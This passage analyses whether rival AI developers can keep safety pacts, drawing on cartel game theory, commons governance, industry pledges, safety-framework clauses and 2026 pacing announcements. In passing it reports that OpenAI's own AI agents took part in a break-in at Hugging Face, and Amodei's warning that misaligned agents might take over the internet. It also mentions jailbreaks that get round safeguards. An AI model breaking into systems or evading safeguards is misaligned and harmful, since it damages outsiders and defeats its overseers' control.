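Firms may see that something has changed without knowing why. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled a cartel in this position, whose members can see the market price but not each other's output. When the price falls, a member may have secretly produced more than agreed, or demand may have been weak. If the members forgave every fall, each could overproduce and blame weak demand, so they have to punish low prices even when nobody has cheated.

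In a simplified version that Ivaldi and colleagues set out, each firm sees only its own price and sales, so it can't tell a rival's secret price cut from a collapse in demand. Firms that suddenly sell nothing start a price war that lasts a fixed number of periods, then return to high prices. The war has to last long enough to make cheating unprofitable, but the firms don't want it to last any longer, because a collapse in demand can start one even when no firm has cheated.

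An AI developer faces a similar puzzle when a rival suddenly releases a much better model, because the rival may have skipped safety work or found a better way to train. Suppose the two firms in the example agree that whenever one appears to have cheated, both will race for a while and then be careful again. Their discount factor is 0.95. They always notice cheating by the next period, but they sometimes suspect a firm that has kept its word. The table shows the shortest race that would deter cheating.

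| Chance per period of a false alarm | Periods of racing needed | Share of the time spent racing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 0% |
| 10% | 4 | 29% |
| 20% | 6 | 55% |
| 25% | 11 | 73% |
| 30% | No length is enough | 100% |

At false alarm rates of up to 25%, neither firm ever cheats, but they can still spend most of their time racing. At a discount factor of 0.76, the agreement would be impossible if false alarms occurred in more than about 12% of periods. Better information about what rivals are doing would therefore be valuable even if all of them were honest.

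If firms punish a rival for breaking a safety pact by racing, they also endanger the outsiders whom the pact should protect, whereas a cartel's price war benefits its customers. The threat to race may not be credible either. Ivaldi and colleagues note that a punishment deters only if firms would want to carry it out once somebody had cheated. A developer that thinks racing could end in catastrophe may prefer not to race, and a rival that knows this has less to fear from cheating.

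A punishment aimed only at the company that cheats might work better. Ivaldi and colleagues mention a European court case about shipping companies that allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete against one company. AI developers could exclude a cheat from shared safety research without speeding up their own work, although this might make the cheat's models more dangerous.

### How people share fisheries and forests

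The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who depend on a common resource such as a fishery, a forest or an irrigation canal. Each user gains by taking more, but everybody loses if they all do. Many economists expected such people to ruin the resource unless a government or a private owner took over. Ostrom and her colleagues found many groups that had avoided this. In one set of case studies, 18 of 25 farmer-managed irrigation systems performed well.

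The researchers found no group that punished cheating by abandoning cooperation for good, the way the two firms in the repeated game do. Successful groups usually started with a small penalty and increased it for repeat offenders. Because these graduated sanctions allow for mistakes, they are a sensible answer to the false alarms in Green and Porter's model.

Long-lasting arrangements had other features in common. Everybody knew who could use the resource and where it ended. Users, or people who answered to them, monitored the resource and how people used it. The rules suited local conditions and shared costs in proportion to benefits, and most of the people affected could help to change them. Users could settle disputes quickly and cheaply, and the government recognised their right to make rules. Where a resource was part of a larger system, users organised its governance in layers.

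Boundaries are hard to enforce in frontier AI. A village can keep strangers off its pasture, but a few developers can't stop another company from training a powerful model, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. Monitoring is also much harder than on a lake, where fishers can see one another's boats, because developers do most of their risky work out of rivals' sight in their own data centres.

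Graduated sanctions look more achievable. Developers could respond to a missed safety test by asking for an explanation, then by publishing the lapse, and only later by ending some form of cooperation. This approach suits small breaches that developers can detect and repair, but it offers little protection against a first offence that causes a catastrophe or puts one firm permanently ahead.

Developers could also write their own rules and set up a quick way to settle disputes, though governments might not recognise their right to do so, partly because of competition law. Sharing costs in proportion to benefits would be harder, since the firms disagree about how large the danger is and which of them is causing it.

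Experiments give some grounds for optimism. When Ostrom and her colleagues let players in a shared-resource game talk face to face, the players often kept promises that nobody could enforce. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines earned about 90% of the maximum possible. In a related experiment in Colombian villages, people who could talk but had no official rule took less from a shared forest than people who faced an outside rule with rare inspections. The heads of AI companies can also talk to one another, but an AI developer might hope to win everything and end the competition, which no player in these games could do.

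### How well does frontier AI fit?

The small number of leading AI developers makes a promise easier to sustain. In the simplest model that Ivaldi and colleagues use, firms share a market equally and a price-cutter briefly captures all of it. For n firms to keep prices high, the discount factor (the weight a firm gives next period's profit relative to this period's) must be at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.50 for two firms, 0.67 for three and 0.80 for five. With more firms, each gets a smaller share of the benefits of restraint and can take more from the others by cheating.

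Weak members are the most likely to cheat, for the same reason. A firm with a fraction s of the market needs a discount factor of at least 1 − s, so a firm with a tenth of the market needs at least 0.90. An agreement between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google might last longer than one that also included a struggling competitor, but it would leave that competitor free to race.

Frequent contact also helps rivals keep their promises, because developers can respond quickly to a release that breaks an agreement. Some of them also do business together. Macaulay noted that a buyer can't push a supplier too far if the supplier is also a large customer. Google and Anthropic depend on each other in a similar way, so a quarrel over safety could be expensive for both.

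A growing market makes patience more worthwhile, since next year's profits will be larger than this year's. In the model of Ivaldi and colleagues, growth of 50% per period lowers the patience required of two firms from 0.50 to 0.33. But growth also attracts new firms, which they say can outweigh this benefit.

New entrants have broken tacit agreements in other industries. In *Market Entry, Fighting Brands and Tacit Collusion*, Bourreau, Sun and Verboven studied three French mobile phone operators that had each held back from offering a wider range of products. When a low-cost competitor entered the market, all three launched low-cost brands to compete with it. The researchers could explain these launches only as a breakdown of tacit collusion. Even the prospect of entry weakens an agreement, because firms have less reason to protect future profits that a newcomer may take anyway. For two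 firms in the model, a 50% chance per period of an entrant that wipes out that period's profits raises the minimum discount factor needed to sustain the agreement from 0.50 to 0.67.

For AI, the likely entrants include Chinese developers that are only months behind. If three American companies held back for a year, a Chinese developer could catch up without breaking any promise. The three might then abandon the agreement even though they still trusted one another.

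Secrecy harms a safety pact even before anyone cheats, because a developer can hide how much it would gain by leaving. *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (2012) analyses an employer that privately knows how well it could do elsewhere. If the employer sets the terms, it wants to exaggerate how much it needs the relationship, so that the worker believes its promises, and then break them. Similarly, a developer with a secret breakthrough might exaggerate its need for a safety pact when it signs, then leave when its lead is large enough.

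The possibility that one firm gains a decisive lead may be the most serious obstacle. Ivaldi and colleagues argue that restraint is harder in innovative markets because a firm that makes a major advance has less need of its rivals' cooperation, and the rivals can do less to punish it. Askell and colleagues raised the possibility in 2019 that AI would be a perpetual race in which firms compete to stay ahead. That would suit repeated cooperation better than a race with a final winner. They considered the case for a definite endpoint speculative, though an endpoint looks less remote now. They also cited research suggesting that even perpetual races tend to produce one dominant firm.

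Rivals have a fair chance of keeping an agreement to wait a set time before each release or to publish certain test results, because they can see a breach quickly and one breach is unlikely to decide the race. They are much less likely to keep a promise to limit secret training, because cheating might go unnoticed for a long time and the cheating firm might gain enough that it no longer cares how the others respond.

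### Harm that the firms don't count

Even if two developers overcome all these obstacles and never break their word, the condition for keeping the promise depends only on the firms' own earnings (18, 10 and 6). It does not include the 5 units of harm that each rushing firm does to outsiders, and it would be the same if that harm were 500 units.

When rivals deal with each other repeatedly, each firm takes account of the harm it does to the other, because the other can retaliate. A patient whose hospital loses its records to an AI agent usually has no way to retaliate. Some harm to outsiders comes back to the firms through lawsuits, lost customers or new laws, and a good agreement would deal with that part, but the rest remains a negative externality.

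Suppose that an extra month of testing would cost each firm 1 unit per period and spare outsiders 3 units of harm for each firm that did it. Society would gain, but the firms would have no financial reason to add the month to their agreement, however much they trusted each other. The conditions that help rivals keep a safety pact would also help them keep a worse agreement, such as one to keep quiet about accidents that would alarm the public.

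## What have AI developers promised and done together?

Since 2023 the leading AI companies have set up one joint organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, and most have signed several joint pledges, usually at a government's invitation. Their exact wording matters because a promise between rivals is easier to keep when a breach is easy to see. None of the pledges sets a penalty for breaking it. Some companies have also written into their own policies what they may do if a rival takes less care.

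### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's home page named only the four founders in August 2026, so it is unclear whether Amazon and Meta still belong. Neither list includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI or any Chinese developer.

The Forum is an industry-funded nonprofit that supports research and publishes advice, for example on how to test a model for dangerous capabilities. In October 2023, its founders and several philanthropists started a fund for independent safety research with a little over $10 million. For comparison, Anthropic took in $11.5 billion in one quarter of 2026, or about $10 million every two hours.

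In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to tell one another in confidence about certain dangers. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists what they may share. One category is weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Another is threats, meaning attempts to break into or tamper with a model, and who might be behind them. Members may also warn one another of "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help make a biological weapon, attack computers or act on its own.

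A company loses little by telling Google about a jailbreak, which may also work on Google's models, and it can hope for similar warnings in return. It loses more by reporting a new capability, because doing so reveals its progress to a competitor. Members are therefore likely to share jailbreaks more readily than capabilities.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and computer security requests that could serve harmless or dangerous purposes. The update included neither the number of warnings nor an example of one company fixing a flaw because another had reported it. It suggests that companies use the agreement, but it is weak evidence that the agreement makes models safer,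 since the Forum was describing its own work.

*The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online comment, points out that the Forum's full agreement is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how members enforce it. The commenter also sees an advantage in a private channel, since a company's lawyers and press officers may let researchers share information with rivals but not publish it.

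The agreement at first covered only Forum members. In February the Forum planned to try sharing information with other frontier developers and was considering further channels that would include governments. In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) described how a developer might informally tell an agency about a new capability or early test results, and called for clearer legal protection for companies that share information.

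The categories look broad enough to cover much of what OpenAI learned from the Hugging Face break-in, but Hugging Face is on neither membership list. The public depends on the members to use what they learn to make models safer, or to pass on a warning.

### Five joint pledges

The joint pledges are public, so it is easier to see what companies agreed to and which ones did not join. Only Anthropic and OpenAI took part in all five.

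| Pledge | Companies | Notable absences | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in July; eight more in September; Apple in 2024 | xAI and all Chinese developers | Published test results, rewards for reporting flaws, labels on AI-made content |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 at first and 20 later, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI | Apple and DeepSeek | Whether each company published a safety framework by February 2025 |
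| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Amazon, Microsoft and all Chinese developers | Whether each company meets deadlines in December and January |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and several smaller firms | Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI and all Chinese developers | Whether test results appear in a shared public repository |
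| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, among others, helped to develop them | Unclear, since the organisers named participants and not signatories | Very little |

The 2023 commitments cover eight subjects, from testing models before release to research on society's greatest challenges. Companies intended to keep them until regulation covered the same issues, according to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). The July version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that trailed the leaders could release its next model without the commitments applying to it. The September version instead covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

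In Seoul, companies made a more demanding promise. Each agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. If a company could not keep a model's risk below its thresholds, it would not develop or release the model. Taken literally, this commits a company to stop even if its rivals continue. But each company sets its own thresholds, judges whether it has crossed them, and can revise its framework later. Outsiders could easily check whether a company had published a framework, and by late 2025 only 12 of the 20 companies had.

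Six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026, two months after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The accord has four points centred on independent audits and stronger internal controls, including steps to stop models from hacking into other systems (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and his administration announced no way to enforce it. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), published by the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the accord a positive step towards self-regulation that leaves other questions open.

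At first the accord had no deadlines. In early December the companies agreed to set up an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. They also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

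These dates make the accord easier to check than the other 2026 pledges. They are mostly deadlines for starting work, though, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire an auditor in December and still show it very little. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses a deadline. The government could at least embarrass the company publicly. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the White House task force in charge of the accord told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

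The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security came out of a meeting that President Macron of France hosted on 9 November. Governments have published different lists of who signed it. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, while Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies. The Dutch list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and leaves out Sakana AI, a Japanese developer. The declaration stayed open to new signatures, which may explain the added countries but doesn't explain why Sakana AI is missing.

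The text also varies between versions. All versions call for quick results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management, but the Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification, which the Canadian version omits.

Developers that signed promised to be able to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. The inclusion of internal use is relevant to OpenAI's 2026 break-ins, which came from agents the company was running itself. The signatories also agreed to disclose their models' known risks, and to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing practice. A company that already uses outside evaluators might not have to change anything. The signatories recognised the value of better arrangements for sharing warnings about serious incidents, and of "exploring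 whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The Frontier Model Forum has had such a mechanism since 2025.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Paris Call sets no shared limits on risk and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks it is too weak. The United States took part in the discussions but did not sign. Google's absence may matter more than the weak wording, because Google is one of the three companies with the strongest models.

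The Dumfries House Principles grew out of a meeting that King Charles held in Scotland in September 2026 and the confidential talks that followed. Most of the ten principles are broad, such as "Prudence at the frontier is common sense". Each comes with practical implications, for example that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most serious decisions in areas such as health and justice. The Ditchley Foundation, the charity that ran the talks, says in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) that the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system. LaCasse, citing the BBC, nevertheless calls the companies signatories.

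No institution checks whether companies follow the principles. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) suggests that the principles could still be useful because campaigners, journalists and regulators can quote them when a company breaks them. This works best when the promise is precise. A journalist could show that a company had removed the right to a human appeal, but would struggle to prove that it had been imprudent.

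### Did companies keep their earlier promises?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders test its models. They answered each question for all 16 signatories, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored the 480 answers separately and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

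The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). The other ten ranged from 53% for IBM to 13% for Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to run a copy of a model. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Only Anthropic indicated that it had a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. A theft from one developer could harm all the others, because the thief could run the model without its safeguards. Some companies may protect their weights better than their scores suggest but withhold the details because publishing them could help an attacker.

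Rewards for outsiders who report flaws came next, at 34%, with half the companies scoring zero. The highest score was 92%, for labelling AI-made images and sound, but half the companies had no models that generate either and could pass without doing anything. The other eight averaged 84%.

On information sharing, every company earned a point for belonging to a forum, because each had joined a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute. Only seven could show that a forum they belonged to shared information about risks, mostly because they were in the Frontier Model Forum. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a formal arrangement for sharing non-public information with the US government.

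The study measures what companies disclosed, not whether they kept their commitments. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, so a company could keep one and still score zero. A high score doesn't prove that a company was careful, either. Wang and colleagues gave Meta a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. OpenAI's top score is also based on evidence from before the April 2025 report that it had cut its testing short.

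Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other companies about 40%. Membership may have helped, since the Forum publishes guidance on meeting such commitments. But its members also include the leading developers of advanced models, which have more to report and face more public attention. Wang and colleagues could not tell how much any company changed because of the pledge. They recommend that signatories publish a report six months later on what they did for each commitment, and that future pledges state what evidence would count as success. The accord of September 2026 now has dates, but it still lacks a clear test of whether an audit is good enough.

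The frameworks that companies promised in Seoul scored lower. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit that later signed the Paris Call, graded 12 of them against 65 criteria for managing risk. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. SaferAI graded the written frameworks, and some companies have since revised theirs.

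The low marks show that companies could have copied many safeguards from one another before anyone had to invent a new one. They don't necessarily mean that a company broke its Seoul promise, because the scale is demanding and the promise left most of the details to each signatory.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

In all five pledges, companies make promises to governments or the public, so Google's promise would still stand if Meta broke its own. The companies' own policies are closer to the repeated game in which each firm is careful as long as the other is, because several policies refer directly to competitors.

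| Document | Condition | What the company may or will do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | A safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building AGI first | Stop competing with the project and start helping it |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, October 2024 version | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Perhaps lower its own safeguards, while acknowledging the overall risk and urging the US government to act |
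| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 version | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | Perhaps not adopt some of its own |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 version | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Perhaps relax its requirements, after confirming that the risks have changed and saying so publicly |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 version | Anthropic believes that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant | Delay its own development |

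OpenAI's charter makes the most generous promise, which is to help a careful rival that is close to success. A typical trigger would be that the rival has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A company that meant this would have less reason to cut corners, because it would not mind losing to a careful rival. Armstrong and colleagues call this attitude low enmity, and in their model it makes the race safer.

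But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival's values were acceptable and how close that rival was. Outsiders could not easily show that it had broken the promise, and competition law might forbid the two companies to stop competing. The charter also predates OpenAI's first commercial product. It is therefore a doubtful guide to what the company would do in 2026.

The clauses from 2024 and 2025 allow a company to reduce its safeguards when competitors do less. Being open about this has some value, because a company that promised to keep every safeguard no matter what might quietly drop them when it began to lose customers. OpenAI says in advance that it may adjust its safeguards, and it promises to announce any adjustment, check that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival. Government officials can also learn from the clause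 that they can't rely on the company's restraint if its rivals show none.

A conditional promise could even discourage a rival from cutting its safeguards. A rival that expects OpenAI to relax its own requirements in response gains less by cutting first, as in the repeated two-firm game.

That game had only two firms, though, and both had made the promise. In practice, developers that have promised nothing can also trigger the clauses. Suppose a Chinese company releases a dangerous open-weight model with weak safeguards. That would meet OpenAI's condition for relaxing its requirements. If OpenAI then relaxes them, Google can point to two developers that lack similar precautions, which gives it a reason to relax its own. The least careful developer could lower the standard for everyone, although it never signed anything and may not care how the others respond.

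Anthropic's 2024 policy justified lowering safeguards on the ground that, once a rival had created a serious danger, Anthropic would add little to it. This might be a good argument for relaxing safeguards against misuse, since a criminal who can already get instructions for a weapon from one unprotected model gains little from a second. It is a much weaker argument for a company to relax control over its own agents, because each company's model can cause an accident on its own. If each of five models has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is 41%.

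A firm can mistake a rival's better research for cheating, so it also matters who decides that a rival has defected. OpenAI's promise to confirm first that the risks have really changed gives some protection against this mistake. Google's 2025 clause has no such step and does not specify how many developers must fall short, which gives Google more freedom but makes its actions harder for everyone else to predict.

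In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to hold back a model whenever it lacked the required safeguards, and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training models while others carried on.

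Gan estimates that a developer acting alone achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would, which partly supports Kaplan. That benefit is meaningful, but the developer gives up a lot to achieve it. Anthropic also continued to exercise restraint in practice, keeping its Mythos-class models from general release until June 2026, four months after it had weakened its written promise. A company may therefore show more or less restraint than its policy suggests.

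The condition for a delay is still troubling because Anthropic has to believe both that it is ahead and that the danger is significant. When several companies are close, each can reasonably think that it is not the leader, and then none of them has to wait. Armstrong and colleagues found that a close race also gives the leader the most reason to cut its precautions, so Anthropic's promise is weakest when the race is most dangerous.

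The worry that one careless developer could release all the others from their commitments outweighs the case for the current clauses, at least for dangers that grow with every careless developer. Apart from OpenAI's charter, the conditions that refer to rivals' behaviour mostly let a company do less. A company could also promise to do more if its rivals did, for example to test every model for an extra month once Google and OpenAI agreed to the same. Such a promise would require nothing of the company until the others joined, and it would leave each company's existing safeguards in place if one of them refused. Several developers moved in this direction when they called for a slower pace in September 2026.

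## What followed the call by leading developers for a slower pace?

Pacing means limiting how fast AI models become more capable, so that safety work can keep up. Leaders of four competing AI developers spoke in favour of it on the same Saturday in September 2026. Their companies' actions before and after that day are the best evidence so far on whether such rivals can restrain themselves.

### A promise to slow down if others did

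Anthropic had made a conditional offer three months earlier. *When AI builds itself*, an essay the company's research institute published in June, is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. The company did not think this had happened yet, but its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its systems in May. One regular test measures how much faster Claude can make a small training program run. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast, and by April Claude could make it run about 52 times as fast. People were still better at choosing which problems to work on.

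Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and it could verify that they had. Several safety frameworks have clauses that let a company drop a safeguard because its rivals lack one. Anthropic's offer does not allow this, but it also does not require Anthropic to slow down before the others do.

The developers were unlikely to act on the call soon, because companies in several countries would first have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. They would also have to check on one another, and Anthropic pointed out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. It thought that one company could pause immediately, but that this would do little except change which company was ahead.

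Scientific American noted that the call came days after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, and that sceptics saw the call as business strategy. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison (2026), proposed that the company with the best model stop using it for frontier AI research and give everyone else access to it. Howard thought that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing. That conclusion seems hasty, since a rival could use the model to build a better one and take the lead. But a leading company could act on the proposal alone, without waiting for anyone to verify anything.

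### OpenAI pauses some of its training

OpenAI slowed some of its work before the September statements. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework.

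The pause lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. OpenAI also began monitoring far more of its training and tests, and estimated that this would add about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. According to SmarterX, Altman wrote that he expected "confidence in safety to increasingly set the pace of AI progress". SmarterX also reported that more than 1,300 employees of AI labs had signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier.

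Axios suggested in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that the delay might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability. Anthropic had already kept its Mythos-class models from general release for similar reasons, but OpenAI delayed training as well as sales.

On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra to more secure systems. In the following week, the computing power it gave to Astra-class models fell by 59%, while the amount it gave to other models rose by 17%, according to figures it later published. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the increase offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total computing power, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

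The data cover a single week and only reinforcement learning. Some of the work on other models may have been safety research, and a smaller model may add less to the company's capabilities than Astra would. Even so, the figures suggest that a company can keep an agreement to pause a particular model and slow down very little because, as OpenAI itself points out, researchers find other uses for the chips.

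### What Amodei proposed

On 12 September, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind over the previous few months. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also thought that agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face break-in, but more capable, could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within six to 12 months such a group of agents might be able to take over the internet.

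People had proposed a pause as early as 2023, but Amodei still thinks it made little sense then. Models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so researchers would have had little to study with the extra time. He compares studying those models to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He argues that researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong, so an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the danger.

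His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like an employee's, a continuing view of its work.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expects some of this to need government help because of competition law.
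3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can check compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step on its own. That step makes it easier to check whether a company is slowing down but does not slow anyone down. The limits on speed are in the second and third steps, which depend on others.

The second step is also limited. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead China, because Chinese developers would otherwise pull ahead. Suppose the lead is six months. If American companies worked at three-quarters of their normal speed and Chinese companies did not slow down, the lead would last two years, but the Americans would have delayed their own progress by only six months in total. Amodei wants a year or two, so by his own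 argument a lead of a few months would not provide enough time. If Chinese developers depend on copying American models, they might slow down too, which would make the lead last longer.

Amodei published the essay just after Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Amodei's company, Anthropic. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Several current employees publicly supported him, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026).

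### What his rivals agreed to

Three competitors replied within nine hours. Only Altman soon added a commitment, and it was not about speed.

| Leader | Reply on 12 September | Commitment by 16 September |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | "Dario is right" | None |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" | To give outside evaluators similar access |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction was correct, but the details needed working through | None |

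None of the three replies contains a promise of self-restraint, although Berkowitz wrote that the day might be remembered as the one when industry leaders "vowed to limit themselves". Musk's reply is still surprising because he had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Hassabis left open the questions an agreement would depend on, such as how slow is slow enough.

Altman went furthest, saying that OpenAI could work on safety without waiting for a law or an exemption from competition law, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. He had announced this potentially expensive decision in an interview the day before Amodei's essay appeared, so it was not a response to the essay.

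Endorsements like these are weak evidence of restraint. In the example of two firms that each choose between being careful and rushing, a firm earns more when its rival is careful, whatever it does itself. A company would therefore want its rivals to believe in pacing whether it intended to slow down or keep racing. The endorsements might still help in a stag hunt, where each company would hold back if it trusted the others to do the same. But companies would have little reason for that trust until others acted on their endorsements.

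### What the companies did by December

The leading developers kept releasing models through the autumn. OpenAI had begun rolling out GPT-6 Astra in early September, about a month after it restricted work on the model. Fortune (2026) reported that it was the first model the company had rated a critical cybersecurity risk. OpenAI scrapped the release of another model in September but released GPT-6.2 by late November. Google released Gemini 4. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and its shares began trading later that month.

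On 30 November, Anthropic announced its own delay, moving the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted at least six more weeks to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as intended. No security incident had forced the delay, and Anthropic said it would wait longer if it had not made enough progress by January.

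Anthropic's other steps appear in Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*:

- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, which delayed some launches.
- It reassigned dozens of technical employees from making models more capable to making them safer and more secure, and was reassigning more than 100 others, including several of the most senior people in charge of capability work.
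- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving future ones.
- It found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

The delay to pretraining is the most convincing of these, because a company in a close race has a strong reason not to delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also went ahead without the verified cooperation it had set as its condition in June. It announced the delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading, so it had public shareholders who might object.

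The 14-day wait resembles a small, temporary version of Howard's proposal. It addresses the process that worries Amodei, in which each model speeds up work on the next. But two weeks is short, and Anthropic can still use its older models for the same research during that time. Amodei called the rule an experiment and said the wait may grow longer.

The pause in releases is harder to interpret, because Fable 5.2 had reached customers only three weeks before the announcement. It also does not stop a company from using its new models internally, where AI speeds up AI research. Moving staff should help safety more directly. It might also slow capability work by taking away senior people, unless AI agents can do much of what they did.

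Neither Google nor SpaceX appears to have announced a comparable delay. The day before Amodei's second essay, according to Constantin, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models' performance. Google was openly benefiting from the process that Amodei wanted the industry to restrain, though this does not prove that it rejected pacing, since Hassabis had never promised a particular limit.

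OpenAI's stated position also changed. In 2025 it had set a goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that Altman and the chief researcher, Jakub Pachocki, later described people and machines working in "tandem" instead. They also called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary. In September, OpenAI had still reported strong progress towards an automated researcher by the same date, though one that would work under human supervision.

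### Has progress slowed?

The most detailed measurements concern Anthropic. METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company between August and October, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including results for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

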